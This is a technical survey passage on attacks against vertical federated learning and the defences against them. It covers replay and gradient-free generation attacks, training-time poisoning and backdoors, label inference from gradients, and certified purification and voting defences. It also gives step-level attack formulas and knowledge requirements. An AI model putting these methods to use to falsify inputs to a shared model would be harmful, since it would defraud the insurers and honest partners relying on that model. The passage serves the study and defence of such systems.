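Qiu and colleagues give their attacker a more modest aim. The false embedding has to work only for samples of one class, such as loan applicants whose result it changes from "not qualified" to "pass". They propose two ways to produce such an embedding, neither of which alters training.

In the replay attack, the firm looks for customers whom the finished model rates "low risk" with high confidence and stores their embeddings. When an accomplice applies, the firm sends one of these genuine embeddings in place of his.

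The generation attack builds a stronger embedding v by trial and error. It tries to lower

ℓ(v) = max over i ≠ t of F(v)_i − F(v)_t

where F(v)_i is the probability that the joint model gives class i, and t is the target class. If the model gives an applicant 0.7 for high risk, 0.2 for medium and 0.1 for low, the gap is 0.6, and the firm wins once the gap is below zero. It cannot compute the gradient, so it nudges one coordinate k of v up and then down by h = 0.01 and takes the slope:

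g_k ≈ [ℓ(v + h·e_k) − ℓ(v − h·e_k)] / 2h

Here e_k is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The attacker starts from a vector of zeros and repeats this up to 300 times, which takes up to 600 predictions. It practises on samples that the model confidently puts in the source class, because a real applicant may be allowed only one application in a given period.

How well this works depends on what share of the features the attacker holds. Qiu and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90% in two-party systems. On three two-class tasks (company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews), the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time once the share exceeded 30%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it needed more than half the features to do well, and on a facial-expression dataset it reached 99% only at a 90% share. The replay attack generally needed more than half the features.

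The share is only a proxy for influence. In a test on Android apps, one party held tables of requested permissions and the other held written descriptions. Replay succeeded every time when the attacker held the tables, which matter more to the classification, and 22.05% of the time when it held the descriptions. The generation attack succeeded every time in both cases.

Pang and colleagues found that a party can dominate the prediction without an attack if the features are split unevenly. When one party held 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST image, 72.40% of its unaltered inputs dominated the prediction. Accuracy was 97.62%, about the same as with an even split, so the insurer could not detect the problem from accuracy.

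The main CIFAR-10 experiments in the hijacking study all try to turn airplanes into automobiles, which is easier than the average pair of classes. When Qiu and colleagues tested every pair, with the attacker holding 30% of the features, this one succeeded 56.74% of the time, more than any other target for airplanes. The average over all 90 pairs works out at about 21%. Turning horses into deer succeeded 87.23% of the time, and turning horses into automobiles 0.01%. An attacker with a minority of the features can therefore often push a sample into a neighbouring class, but can't reliably reach the class it chooses.

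### The optional poisoning phase

An attacker with few features can increase its influence by also interfering in training. Halfway through training, Qiu and colleagues' attacker adds a fixed vector of random noise, r, to its embeddings for 1% of the samples in the target class. On CIFAR-10 that is 50 of the 50,000 images, a tenth of the proportion that VILLAIN poisoned. After training, the generation attack starts its search from r instead of from zeros, because the top model should now be more sensitive near r.

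When the attacker held half the features on CIFAR-10, this raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. The noise did not usually work as a backdoor trigger on its own. When the attacker held 30% of the features, sending r alone succeeded almost 0% of the time, and poisoning 9% of the target class raised that only to just over 10%. But on advertising clicks and film reviews, r alone had a high success rate once the attacker held more than half the features.

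The two views are partly compatible, because a small amount of poisoning, too weak to make a working backdoor, can still make false features at inference much more effective. A defender who tests only for triggers could miss this poisoning.

### Two countermeasures

Qiu and colleagues tried two changes to the top model. The first normalises each party's embedding, which removes the advantage of sending large numbers and distorts the small perturbations that the generation attack relies on. Against an attacker who had also poisoned training, it cut the success rate on the bankruptcy data from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. On MNIST, with 30% of the features, success fell from 85% to 0%. Normalisation made little difference once the attacker held more than half the features. Qiu and colleagues suggest an attacker could get around it with a search method that doesn't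 estimate gradients, but they did not test one.

The second countermeasure was dropout, which sets some of the top model's internal values to zero at random during training so that the model relies less on any one pattern. It barely affected the attacks on the bankruptcy and advertising data. At the highest dropout rate, the replay attack worked better on those datasets, possibly because dropout had weakened the honest party's features too. On the image datasets, the generation attack almost stopped working, but main-task accuracy also fell rapidly, to a level close to guessing that would make the model useless to the insurer.

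Normalisation adds little overhead and helps against a party with little data. Neither measure helps much against a party whose features contribute a lot to accurate predictions.

### Systems with more than two parties

The existence proof carries over to any number of parties. Pang and colleagues treat all the honest parties as one, and if input values can be arbitrarily large, the attacker's input can outweigh their combined contribution as long as the attacker's weights aren't zero. To test whether an attacker could find such inputs, they repeated the search with three and five parties, this time giving the attacker access to the model's gradients. The table shows the percentage of the attacker's inputs that could be made to dominate at the 95% threshold.

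| Parties | MNIST, unlimited changes | MNIST, limited changes | CIFAR-10, unlimited changes | CIFAR-10, limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9 | 34.5 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 56.0 | 9.4 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 3.2 | 64.4 | 49.3 |

Each added party also took features away from the attacker, whose part of an MNIST image shrank from 14 columns to 11 and then 8. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% while they increased the number of parties from two to ten. The attack's success rate rose on both datasets. They argue that a party with 10% of the features is powerless against a single party with 90% but can compete with nine others that have 10% each.

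These results suggest that the attacker's weight relative to the strongest honest party matters more than the number of parties. They provide little evidence about a system with a hundred small parties. Pang and colleagues consider that case less pressing because most real designs have two parties, and four at most, but the sensor networks in *CoPur* are a reason to care about it. An outside attacker might also choose which parties to compromise, as Yao, Li and colleagues assume in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*.

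A successful dominating input overrides only normal data. If two attackers want different classes, they can't both control the prediction. With two uncoordinated attackers among five parties on MNIST, one of them got the class it wanted in 93.48% of predictions.

### The access these attacks assume

None of the attacks needs another party's model, but most of them need to see what the joint model outputs.

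| Attack | Sees the joint output | Labels needed | Needed from the other party's data | Acts in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating input, by estimated gradients | Yes | None | About 20 records, or the range of each feature | No |
| Replay | Yes, as probabilities | None | Nothing | No |
| Generation | Yes, as probabilities | None | Nothing | No |
| Replay or generation with poisoning | Yes, as probabilities | 1% of the target class | Nothing | Yes |
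| Replay or generation with a stand-in model | No | 1% of all samples | Nothing | Yes |

An insurer might well keep its predictions private. An accomplice who applied for insurance would learn whether he had been accepted, but a yes or no gives too little information to estimate gradients. Qiu and colleagues argue that a party often has a legitimate reason to see the probabilities, since they are needed to calculate each party's share when payment depends on contribution. If that is right, such a payment scheme gives a dishonest party both a motive and the information it needs. When they withheld the model's output, the attacker had to train a substitute model on a few known labels. The attacks then succeeded less often, though they remained strong when the attacker held more than half the features.

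Later work on the same kind of attack starts by criticizing these assumptions. *VTarbel* (2025) calls access to the model's outputs unrealistic and says that earlier attacks ignore the anomaly detectors that real systems run. In *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu and Jiang object that most attacks need queries to the server, some complete test samples, or labelled images from the training domain, and they propose a method that they present as more practical.

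## The case for assuming an all-knowing minority with no limit on magnitude

A defence that works against a party with complete knowledge also works against one that knows less, so a defender who assumes complete knowledge has less need to estimate what a malicious party can realistically find out. The insurer cannot check what the wearables firm knows. The firm may have hired someone from the insurer's data team, or paid some of the clinic's patients for their records.

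In *CoPur*, Liu and colleagues also argue from the history of adversarial attacks. Researchers kept proposing defences that stopped existing attacks, and others then designed new attacks to get round them. An experiment shows only that a defence resists the attacks tested. Liu and colleagues want a certificate instead, a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed.

A threat model has to exclude some attackers, because no defence can help if every party is malicious. *RVFR* and *CoPur* exclude those that control half of the parties or more.

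### Two versions of the worst case

The attacker in *RVFR* knows the features of every party and the labels on the server. It chooses up to αM parties to control. During training, these parties plant a backdoor, with the trigger in a small share β of the samples. At inference, they send whatever embeddings best produce the target class, though Liu and colleagues define this step only for samples that carry the trigger.

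In *CoPur*, where one operator owns all the sensors, the attacker acts only at inference. Liu and colleagues expect that a malicious company in vertical learning would attack in both phases. For inference they describe three threat models:

- Model A: the compromised parties send false embeddings, which they choose together to produce the target class.
- Model B: the compromised parties send nothing, and the attacker chooses which ones fall silent.
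- Model C: some compromised parties send false embeddings and others send nothing, with at most αM in total.

| | RVFR | CoPur |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Training and inference | Inference |
| Attacker's knowledge | All features and all labels | No stated limit |
| Malicious parties | A minority | A minority |
| Poisoned training samples | A small share β | None |
| Size of a false embedding | No limit | No limit |
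| Withheld embeddings | Not covered | Covered |

### Five parties, one of them lying

Suppose five parties measure the same thing and should all send 1, but one sends 100. The active party receives (1, 1, 1, 1, 100). It knows that genuine embeddings would all be equal, so it looks for the number t that makes (t, t, t, t, t) best fit what it received.

An obvious method is projection, which picks the closest point on the line of equal values. This minimises the sum of squared differences, so the answer is the mean, 104/5 = 20.8. The liar has moved the result a long way and can move it further by sending a larger number, such as 1,000,000, which makes the mean about 200,000.

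The active party can instead minimise the sum of the plain distances:

4 · |1 − t| + |100 − t|

The total distance is 99 at t = 1 and 158.4 at t = 20.8. Raising t from 1 to 2 moves it one unit closer to the liar's number but one unit further from each of the four honest numbers, so the total rises by 3. The best answer is the median, 1, however large the false number is.

If two liars both send 100, the median is still 1, but a third liar sending 100 raises it to 100 because more parties then send the false value than the true one. The worst-case view therefore has to assume that liars are a minority.

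### From five numbers to real embeddings

Real parties do not all send the same number, but their embeddings are related. Fit people tend to have better health records, so the wearables firm's embedding is related to the clinic's. *RVFR* and *CoPur* assume that these relations confine genuine joined embeddings to a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as equality confined the five values to a line.

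The active party learns the surface with an autoencoder. An encoder E compresses the joined embedding h into a shorter code, and a decoder D reconstructs the embedding from the code. After training, D(E(h)) is close to h if h is genuine. The points that the autoencoder reproduces form the learned surface.

The attacker can change only the embeddings of the parties it controls. The active party therefore receives h = h* + e, where h* is the true joined embedding and e is zero in the block of every honest party. Ideally, the active party would look for the point c on the surface that disagrees with the fewest parties. That search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so Liu and colleagues replace the count with a sum of distances:

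min over c of Σ_i ‖h_i − c_i‖, subject to D(E(c)) = c

The formula takes the Euclidean length of the difference between the embedding each party sent and the one it should have sent according to c, then adds up these lengths without squaring them. This sum is the ℓ2,1-norm of the difference. The active party feeds the solution to the top model in place of the embeddings it received. *CoPur* calls this feature purification.

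Separating a structured signal from errors confined to a few blocks is an older idea than vertical learning. *Corrupted Sensing* (2013) proved recovery results of this kind for linear measurements.

Projection fails here for the same reason as in the example. If P is the projection onto a flat surface, then

P h − h* = P e

so the error grows in proportion to the false part of the embedding, unless that part happens to be perpendicular to the surface.

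### The condition for exact recovery

Take any two different points on the surface and let v be the difference between them, with a block v_i for each party. Let q be the number of malicious parties, with q < M/2. Purification recovers the true embedding exactly if, for every such v and every choice of q parties,

Σ_honest ‖v_i‖ > Σ_malicious ‖v_i‖

In words, any two genuine records must differ more in the honest parties' data than in the malicious parties' data.

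The proof compares the true embedding h* with any other point h* − v. At h*, the honest parties' terms are zero because those parties sent the truth. Moving to h* − v raises each honest party's term to ‖v_i‖ and, by the triangle inequality, can reduce each malicious party's term by at most ‖v_i‖. If the condition holds, the total goes up, so h* is the unique minimum.

The false part e does not appear in the condition, and the proof covers every e the attacker could choose, so we can assume that the attacker knows everything and can make e as large as it likes. With five identical parties, ‖v_i‖ is the same for every block, so the condition becomes 4 > 1 with one malicious party and 3 > 2 with two. Both hold, but with three malicious parties it becomes 2 > 3 and fails.

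When embeddings are missing, the sums include only the parties that responded. If some parties are silent but none lie, the condition becomes much weaker and requires only that any two points on the surface differ in at least one received embedding.

No autoencoder reproduces embeddings perfectly, so *CoPur* also contains an approximate version. Suppose the autoencoder's total error on the true embedding is at most δ, and the honest sum exceeds the malicious one by more than 2δ whenever ‖v‖ > Δ. The recovered embedding then lies within Δ of the one the autoencoder would have produced without an attack. To guarantee the prediction as well, the active party needs a top model whose output doesn't change within that distance. Liu and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. Their published accuracies come from a model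 without smoothing because, according to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, it usually changed accuracy by less than 1%.

### How much redundancy the guarantee requires

Suppose two of the insurer's customers have identical application-form embeddings but different activity and health records. The insurer receives the shared application embedding, the first customer's health embedding and the second customer's activity embedding. Either the record belongs to the first customer and the wearables firm is lying, or it belongs to the second and the clinic is lying. Both explanations involve exactly one liar and fit the data perfectly, so no method can determine which is right.

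The recovery condition rules out such pairs. It can hold for every choice of q malicious parties only if the embeddings of any M − 2q parties determine all the others. With three parties, one of them malicious, each party's embedding must determine the other two. But if the insurer could work out the clinic's embedding from the wearables firm's, it would have little need for the clinic. Companies usually join a vertical system because each has information the others lack, and purification cannot protect information that only one party has.

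The theorem gives no protection with two parties, because q must then be below 1. According to Pang and colleagues, most real designs have two parties.

Sensors fit the guarantee better because a phone's accelerometer and a watch's accelerometer record much the same movement. With ten sensors, two of them malicious, the guarantee only requires that the readings of any six determine those of the other four.

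By a dimension count, if each of M parties sends k numbers and the surface has r dimensions, the condition can hold for every choice of q malicious parties only if r ≤ (M − 2q) · k. On NUS-WIDE, *CoPur* used four parties that each sent 60 numbers, and an autoencoder with a 150-dimensional code. The limit for one malicious party is 2 · 60 = 120, so if the trained autoencoder used all 150 dimensions, the exact guarantee could not have covered every choice of that party. It might still have covered the party that attacked, since the condition is weaker once the malicious party is fixed. The other dataset had ten parties that each sent 32 numbers, which is enough for any two malicious parties (6 · 32 = 192) but not any three (4 · 32 = 128).

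A system that passes this check may still fail the condition, which also depends on the sizes of the differences. Liu and colleagues define a "leverage constant", the smallest share of any difference v that can fall in the honest blocks. The condition holds if this constant is above 0.5. When all parties send the same embedding and a tenth of them lie, it is 0.9. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, Liu and colleagues can currently calculate the constant only in extreme cases like this one. An insurer that installs the defence would therefore not know whether its own system meets the condition for the guarantee.

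The active party also has to find the minimum. The theorem describes the best point on the surface, but the implementation searches for it by gradient descent, which can stop at a worse point if the surface is curved. The search takes a few seconds per sample on the hardware that Liu and colleagues used. An insurer could wait that long to decide on a policy, but a system that reacts to live sensor readings may not be able to.

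### Learning the surface when the training data are poisoned

CoPur learns its surface from embeddings that nobody has tampered with. *RVFR* drops this assumption and uses four stages:

1. Quarantined training. The server trains each party's bottom model separately, with a temporary top model for that party alone, so a malicious party cannot corrupt the gradients that honest parties receive.
2. Learning the surface. The server disconnects from the parties and trains an autoencoder on the recorded embeddings, using a method that tolerates some corrupted samples.
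3. Purification. It cleans each training sample by the same minimisation of summed distances as in CoPur.
4. Server training. It trains the final top model on the purified embeddings and the labels.

At inference, the server purifies each new joined embedding before it makes the prediction.

The second stage relies on the poisoned samples being rare. Put the joined embeddings side by side in a matrix H, with one column per training sample. A backdoor corrupts only the columns of triggered samples. For a flat surface, an existing method called Robust PCA splits H into a clean part L and a corruption E by solving

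min over L and E of ‖L‖_* + λ · Σ_j ‖E_j‖, subject to H = L + E

where E_j is the corruption of sample j. The nuclear norm ‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, and it is small when the columns of L lie close to a surface of few dimensions. The number λ balances the two terms. The method finds the correct surface if

β / (1 − β) ≤ 9 / (121 · μ · r)

where r is again the number of dimensions. The incoherence μ, which is at least 1, is large when some direction of the surface depends on only a few samples, because an attacker who corrupts those samples can erase that direction.

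The limit on β is strict. With the best possible incoherence, μ = 1, and a surface of 10 dimensions, the guarantee holds only if the attacker poisons at most 0.74% of the samples. With 32 dimensions, the limit is 0.23%. VILLAIN poisoned 1%, which the guarantee covers only if the surface has seven dimensions or fewer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when it isn't met.

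Liu and colleagues prove that their autoencoder finds the same surface as Robust PCA when it has no non-linear activations and its code has exactly r numbers. They have no such proof for a curved surface. Their theorem about recovering individual embeddings assumes that the autoencoder has already captured the right surface.

β therefore determines whether the active party can learn the surface from poisoned training data, and α determines whether it can then repair a particular embedding. Once the active party has learned the surface correctly, an attacker that controls few enough parties can falsify their embeddings for every sample at inference without weakening the guarantee.

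The limit on β also rests on the claim that an attacker behaves well on most samples because it wants the system to stay accurate. This fits a backdoor attacker, but a saboteur has no such reason. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* describes a single party that significantly lowers the system's accuracy by corrupting its features during training, which breaks the statistical links between its data and the other parties' data. Purification depends on links of this kind. If a party falsifies all its training embeddings, β is 1 and the autoencoder learns a surface that includes the false embeddings. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) likewise concludes that RVFR's effectiveness depends on a low-dimensional feature space and a majority of well-intentioned parties.

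### What RVFR achieved against a planted backdoor

Liu and colleagues tested RVFR against gradient replacement, the backdoor attack of Liu, Yi and Chen, on NUS-WIDE, a dataset of tagged photographs. With two parties, one held the image features and the malicious party held the text features. With four, two parties shared the image features and two shared the text features, so the attacker had 500 text features instead of 1,000. The table gives main-task accuracy and then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

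| Defence | Two parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 / 99.3 | 86.4 / 49.3 |
| Noise added to gradients | 82.4 / 35.3 | 85.3 / 31.7 |
| Small gradients set to zero | 84.4 / 23.5 | 86.2 / 12.7 |
| RVFR | 86.2 / 9.5 | 83.5 / 3.6 |

RVFR weakened the backdoor more than the other defences in both settings. The recovery theorem cannot explain the most striking result, the fall from 99.3% to 9.5% with two parties, because the theorem requires more than half of the blocks to be clean, and with one malicious party out of two, exactly half are. The defence evidently helped there, but the experiment does not separate the effect of purification from that of quarantined training.

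With four parties, the theorem covers one malicious party. Here RVFR reduced main-task accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, more than either of the other defences. Quarantine may be partly responsible, because bottom models that train alone cannot learn to complement each other. Gradient sparsification cut the backdoor's success rate to 12.7% with almost no loss of accuracy, so an insurer that expected only this attack might reasonably choose it.

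The experiment used a much weaker attacker than the threat model describes. Gradient replacement does not use the other parties' features, or any label except that of one known sample. At inference, the malicious party never searched for the most damaging embedding.

*RVFR* also claims protection against adversarial features at inference, but none of its experiments test false embeddings on samples without a trigger. The claim rests on the recovery theorem, whose proof does not involve a trigger. The theorem therefore applies to such samples, but only under conditions that nobody has checked for a trained system. *CoPur*, by four of the same five researchers, states a year later that vertical learning has no certifiable defence against adversarial attacks at inference.

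### What CoPur achieved against targeted false embeddings

*CoPur* provides the missing kind of test, though with clean training. Liu and colleagues used NUS-WIDE with four parties and ExtraSensory, a collection of phone and watch readings, with ten. The ExtraSensory task was to tell whether one person was sitting, using 1,721 training samples and 465 test samples from that person.

In each case the last party was malicious. On NUS-WIDE it held half of the text features and tried to make the model predict "grass". On ExtraSensory it supplied the time of day and tried to make the model predict the opposite of the true label. The malicious party knew the top model and every honest embedding, and it repeatedly changed its own embedding in the direction that most increased the target class's score. This is standard projected gradient descent, except that Liu and colleagues left out the step that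 keeps the change small. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 40.4 ± 16.9 |
| Projection onto the surface | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 53.6 ± 35.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3 | 42.4 ± 17.9 |
| Randomised smoothing of the malicious block only | 48.7 ± 10.1 | 42.0 ± 17.8 |
| Votes from random subsets of parties | 65.3 ± 5.3 | 59.6 ± 27.5 |
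| Training on attacked embeddings | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 19.8 ± 34.1 |
| Training with one attacked block at a time | 7.3 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| CoPur | 83.7 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 5.0 |

The results are evidence against defences that assume small changes. Training on attacked embeddings, a standard protection for image classifiers, was almost useless, even though the defender knew the target class. Smoothing one block also did poorly, although the test unrealistically let the defender know which party was malicious.

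Purification's advantage over projection is less clear. On NUS-WIDE, purification did only 2.4 points better, so most of the protection came from the learned surface and little from summing distances instead of squaring them. On ExtraSensory it did 25 points better, but projection's results varied so widely between runs that its average is a poor guide to any single run. The stronger argument for CoPur on that dataset is that its results were more consistent.

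Without an attack, the CoPur defence reached 85.7% accuracy on ExtraSensory, slightly above the undefended system's 83.5%. Liu and colleagues think the learned surface also removes ordinary sensor noise.

On ExtraSensory, missing embeddings alone did little harm, and the undefended system still scored 83.2% without the audio and phone-state readings. Missing embeddings did more harm when combined with a false one. When the phone's accelerometer and audio were missing and the time of day was false, the undefended system fell to 25.2%, projection to 65.6% and CoPur to 71.6%. On NUS-WIDE, with one party missing and one malicious, CoPur fell to 71.8%, close to projection's 70.7%.

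The attacker in these experiments knew a lot, but it followed the gradient of the top model's loss as if its embedding would reach the top model without being purified first. An all-knowing attacker would search for an embedding that still works after purification, perhaps by imitating another genuine point on the surface. Liu and colleagues designed an untargeted feature-flipping attack to defeat projection, but it uses no information about the purifier either. If the recovery condition held, this would not matter, because no embedding could get through. Nobody has calculated whether it held on either dataset, so the 83.7% and 79.0% are results against one strong attack and may be higher than CoPur would achieve in the worst case.

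In *VFLIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) come closer to such a test for backdoors. They too assume that fewer than half of the parties are malicious and that embeddings have no size limit, and they train their autoencoder on poisoned embeddings. They then tested an attacker that knows the defence and tries to corrupt the autoencoder, which it could do only by weakening its own backdoor. VFLIP has no certificate, so this evidence covers only the attack strategy they tested.

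### Certificates that an active party can calculate

Many certified defences depend on a limit to the attacker's changes. *SAGG* (2026) studies models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, each with its own encoder. If an attacker alters only one input v, the prediction stays the same as long as the change is smaller than

margin / (2 · L_v)

where the margin is the winning class's lead over the next one and L_v limits how fast the scores can change with that input. With a lead of 3 and L_v = 0.5, any change shorter than 3 is harmless. The active party can calculate this radius, but it is worthless against a party that sends 100. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar radius for systems that make a separate prediction from each input and then combine them. In horizontal federated learning, *CRFL* (2021) certifies models against backdoors that stay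 within a fixed bound.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, avoid a size limit by voting. They divide the features among separate models, train each on its own share, and let the majority decide. A false feature can change only the vote of the model that uses it, whether the attacker falsifies it in training, at inference or in both. If the winning class has n_1 votes and the runner-up n_2, the decision survives the corruption of

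⌊(n_1 − n_2 − t) / 2⌋

models, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 14 votes against 7, the attacker can corrupt three models without changing the result. It may falsify its features in every training sample, so the certificate has no limit on β either.

Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using the method on data from many independent sensors. A vertical system could apply it by giving each party one vote, which in effect extends RVFR's quarantine to the prediction. This also requires redundancy, but of a weaker kind. Each party's data only have to predict the label most of the time, so the clinic's data need not determine the wearables firm's embedding.

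The drawback is that no model can learn how features from different parties interact. If high activity is a good sign in most customers but a warning in those with a particular heart condition, neither the wearables firm's model nor the clinic's can learn this. Hammoudeh and Lowd used two regression datasets as stand-ins for vertical data. When they tuned the system so that its median certificate covered one false feature out of 128, 85.3% of temperature predictions were within 3°C, compared with 76.1% when it covered four. For house prices, with 352 features, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 65.5% as the median certificate rose from one false feature to three.

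A small number of parties is a problem here as well. The insurer has three votes, so it can certify a decision against one malicious party only if all three agree.

A newer guarantee for vertical learning itself covers detection but not repair. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025) proposes an auditing scheme that detects a dishonest party with 99.99% probability once it has tampered with more than 5.4% of its inferences. This would expose a party that falsifies embeddings on a large scale, but a firm that cheats for one accomplice among a thousand applicants tampers with 0.1% of its inferences, far below the threshold.

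## How much a malicious party knows, and the view that studies assume too much

CoPur's attacker sees every embedding in the system. Zhao and colleagues instead consider what the wearables firm would know if it received only what the protocol has to send it. The firm gets customer identifiers and, during training, a gradient for each embedding it sends. The protocol does not require the insurer to reveal that the labels are risk ratings or that there are three of them.

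Published backdoor attacks assume that the attacker knows more. Every attack that Zhao and colleagues reviewed needs a way to identify samples of the target class, and most start from at least one whose label the attacker already knows. Some also need the full label space, meaning the number of classes or labelled samples from every class. A few need the top model's class probabilities.

In the threat model that Zhao and colleagues call practical, a malicious party has the same powers as in other studies but starts without labels, a list of classes or any idea what the model predicts. They find that no existing backdoor attack is feasible under these conditions.

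The review does not cover attacks that use false features at inference. The same conditions would also rule out most targeted attacks of this kind, because the attacker has to know which class it wants and how to recognise it. A party that only wants to make predictions worse could still attack, because it doesn't need to know anything about the task.

### How an attacker could start from nothing

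Zhao and colleagues also outline how a party with no knowledge might plant a backdoor, though they do not build the attack. The party would sort the training samples into groups whose members probably share a label, then plant a separate trigger for each group. After the system goes live, the party would try the triggers and watch what happens.

Suppose the wearables firm ends up with three groups. It recruits three high-risk accomplices and adds a different trigger to each one's embedding when he applies. If only the second accomplice gets cheap cover, the firm has found the trigger for "low risk" with just a handful of applications, even though nobody told it that the system rates risk.

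Planting several triggers at once is harder than planting one. VILLAIN, for example, uses the same pattern for any target class. Some triggers also interfere with one another, and the top model tends to learn the one for the most common class at the expense of the rest. Zhao and colleagues extended existing attacks to all four classes of a satellite-image dataset, and one of them, BackSplitVFL, succeeded every time on the most common class and never on the other three. If most of the insurer's customers are medium-risk, the firm might get a reliable trigger for the medium-risk rating, which no accomplice wants.

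### A ladder of knowledge

Several recent attacks are designed to need less knowledge than earlier ones. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) starts from one known label. Liu and Jiang's PGAC attack uses labelled images from elsewhere. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, adapts PGAC to graphs as SGAC. *VTarbel* relies on the labels that the finished system predicts.

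The table groups these and earlier attacks by what a malicious party must know before attacking, apart from its own features, embeddings and gradients. BackSplitVFL, LMP, PMP, LFBA and BAEVFL are further backdoor attacks from the review by Zhao and colleagues.

| What the party knows | How the wearables firm might learn it | Attacks that start there |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No effort needed | Sabotage by noise or silence |
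| One sample of the target class | An employee holds a policy and knows his own rating | Gradient replacement; VILLAIN; BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues); HASSLE, which also needs the number of classes |
| Some samples of the target class | Several policyholders share their ratings | BackSplitVFL; LMP; PMP; LFBA; BAEVFL |
| Samples of every class | Policyholders with each rating help, or another insurer sells labelled records | BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues); PGAC and SGAC, with labels from another source |
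| The predicted label of every sample | The insurer returns its decisions to its partners | VTarbel, which also needs the number of classes |
| The output probabilities | The insurer reports scores so that partners can check their pay | Replay and generation (Qiu and colleagues); dominating inputs (Pang and colleagues), which also need some records from the other party or the range of its features |
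| The top model and all embeddings | Someone on the insurer's data team leaks them | The attackers in CoPur's experiments |

The attacker in RVFR's threat model belongs near the bottom of the table because it knows every party's features and every label. Two other attacks are harder to place. Li and colleagues describe Silent Poisoning as needing no labels, which would put it in the top row, but a party that steers embeddings towards a target class must have some way to recognise that class. The attacker in *Is the Trigger Essential?* trains honestly and acts alone, but it starts by inferring labels, so it also has to connect samples with classes.

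The rows are only roughly in order. A party that sees predicted labels can use them as approximate labels for every class, but it gets them after training, when it is too late to plant a backdoor.

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study and the one in VILLAIN or HASSLE differ by knowledge of only one label. Ways to get that label, according to He and Chang, include phishing, stolen passwords and bribing a customer whom both companies serve. One label is therefore easy to get, and the disagreement is about how much a party can do with it.

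### Why gradients reveal labels

He and Chang work out when the gradient that a party receives depends on the label in a way the party can use. Take a top model with a single layer, which multiplies the joined embedding h by a matrix w to get one score per class. The gradient for a sample is

∂ℓ/∂h = wᵀ(s − y)

where s holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. Early in training, the model gives each of the C classes a probability of about 1/C, so the gradient is roughly

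−(1 − 1/C) · w_y + (1/C) · Σ_{c ≠ y} w_c

where w_c is the row of w that produces the score for class c. With ten classes, the true class's row has a weight of −0.9 and each other row has a weight of 0.1. The true class therefore largely determines the direction of the gradient.

A party can compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the rows of w are perpendicular and equally long, the gradients of two samples have a similarity of 1 when the samples are of the same class and −1/(C − 1) when they are of different classes, or about −0.11 with ten classes. A party that knows one low-risk customer can then find the other low-risk customers.

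With two classes, the similarity between samples of different classes is −1, whatever the rows are. If the insurer's model only accepts or rejects, the firm could sort past customers into two groups by the direction of their gradients without knowing a single label. It would then only have to find out which group was which. This sorting is the first step that Zhao and colleagues set for an attacker with no knowledge, and in a simple two-class system the gradients are enough to complete it. *LEA* (2026), a paper on label inference, likewise lists the length and direction of the gradient as clues to two-class labels, even when the top model is trainable.

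A deeper top model hides the signal at first, because its random starting weights scramble the gradient directions and its ReLU units block different parts of the gradient for different samples. After some training, samples of the same class tend to activate the same units, so the signal partly returns. HASSLE therefore ignores the first epoch. In each later epoch up to a chosen point, it measures the similarity between the known sample's gradient and every other sample's, and averages the results.

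The attacker then decides how many samples to mark. On CIFAR-10, it divides the 50,000 training images by the ten classes, expects 5,000 in the target class, and marks the 1,250 with the highest similarity. HASSLE therefore needs the number of classes. The estimate assumes classes of similar size, but marking only a quarter of the expected number allows for a target class that is smaller than average.

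### How reliable label inference is in practice

He and Chang compared several inference methods on the same systems. The table gives each method's precision, the percentage of marked samples that belonged to the target class. All results are for a three-layer top model. The figures for random guessing follow from the number of classes.

| Dataset | Random guessing | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | HASSLE |
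|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.4 | 75.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 100 |
| ImageNette | 10 | 10.8 | 94.6 | 100 |
| NUS-WIDE, five classes | about 20 | 14.6 | 99.5 | 100 |

Bai and colleagues reported a precision of 96.08% for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10. He and Chang attribute the gap between this figure and their own result to embedding swapping, the step in which VILLAIN substitutes the known sample's embedding and checks whether the gradient grows. A top model with several layers may barely react to a wrong substitute. It may also become less confident about a correct one, because it has never seen that combination of embeddings. However, He and Chang also replaced VILLAIN's thresholds with a fixed quota of samples and used different training settings, which may account for part of the gap.

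HASSLE's perfect scores also did not hold in every setting. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, its precision fell to 84% with a four-layer top model and 41.6% with five layers. When the active party clipped the gradients and added random noise, precision on CIFAR-10 fell to 40.2% at the highest noise level tested. At that level, the complete attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, while main-task accuracy dropped from about 83% to 79.9%.

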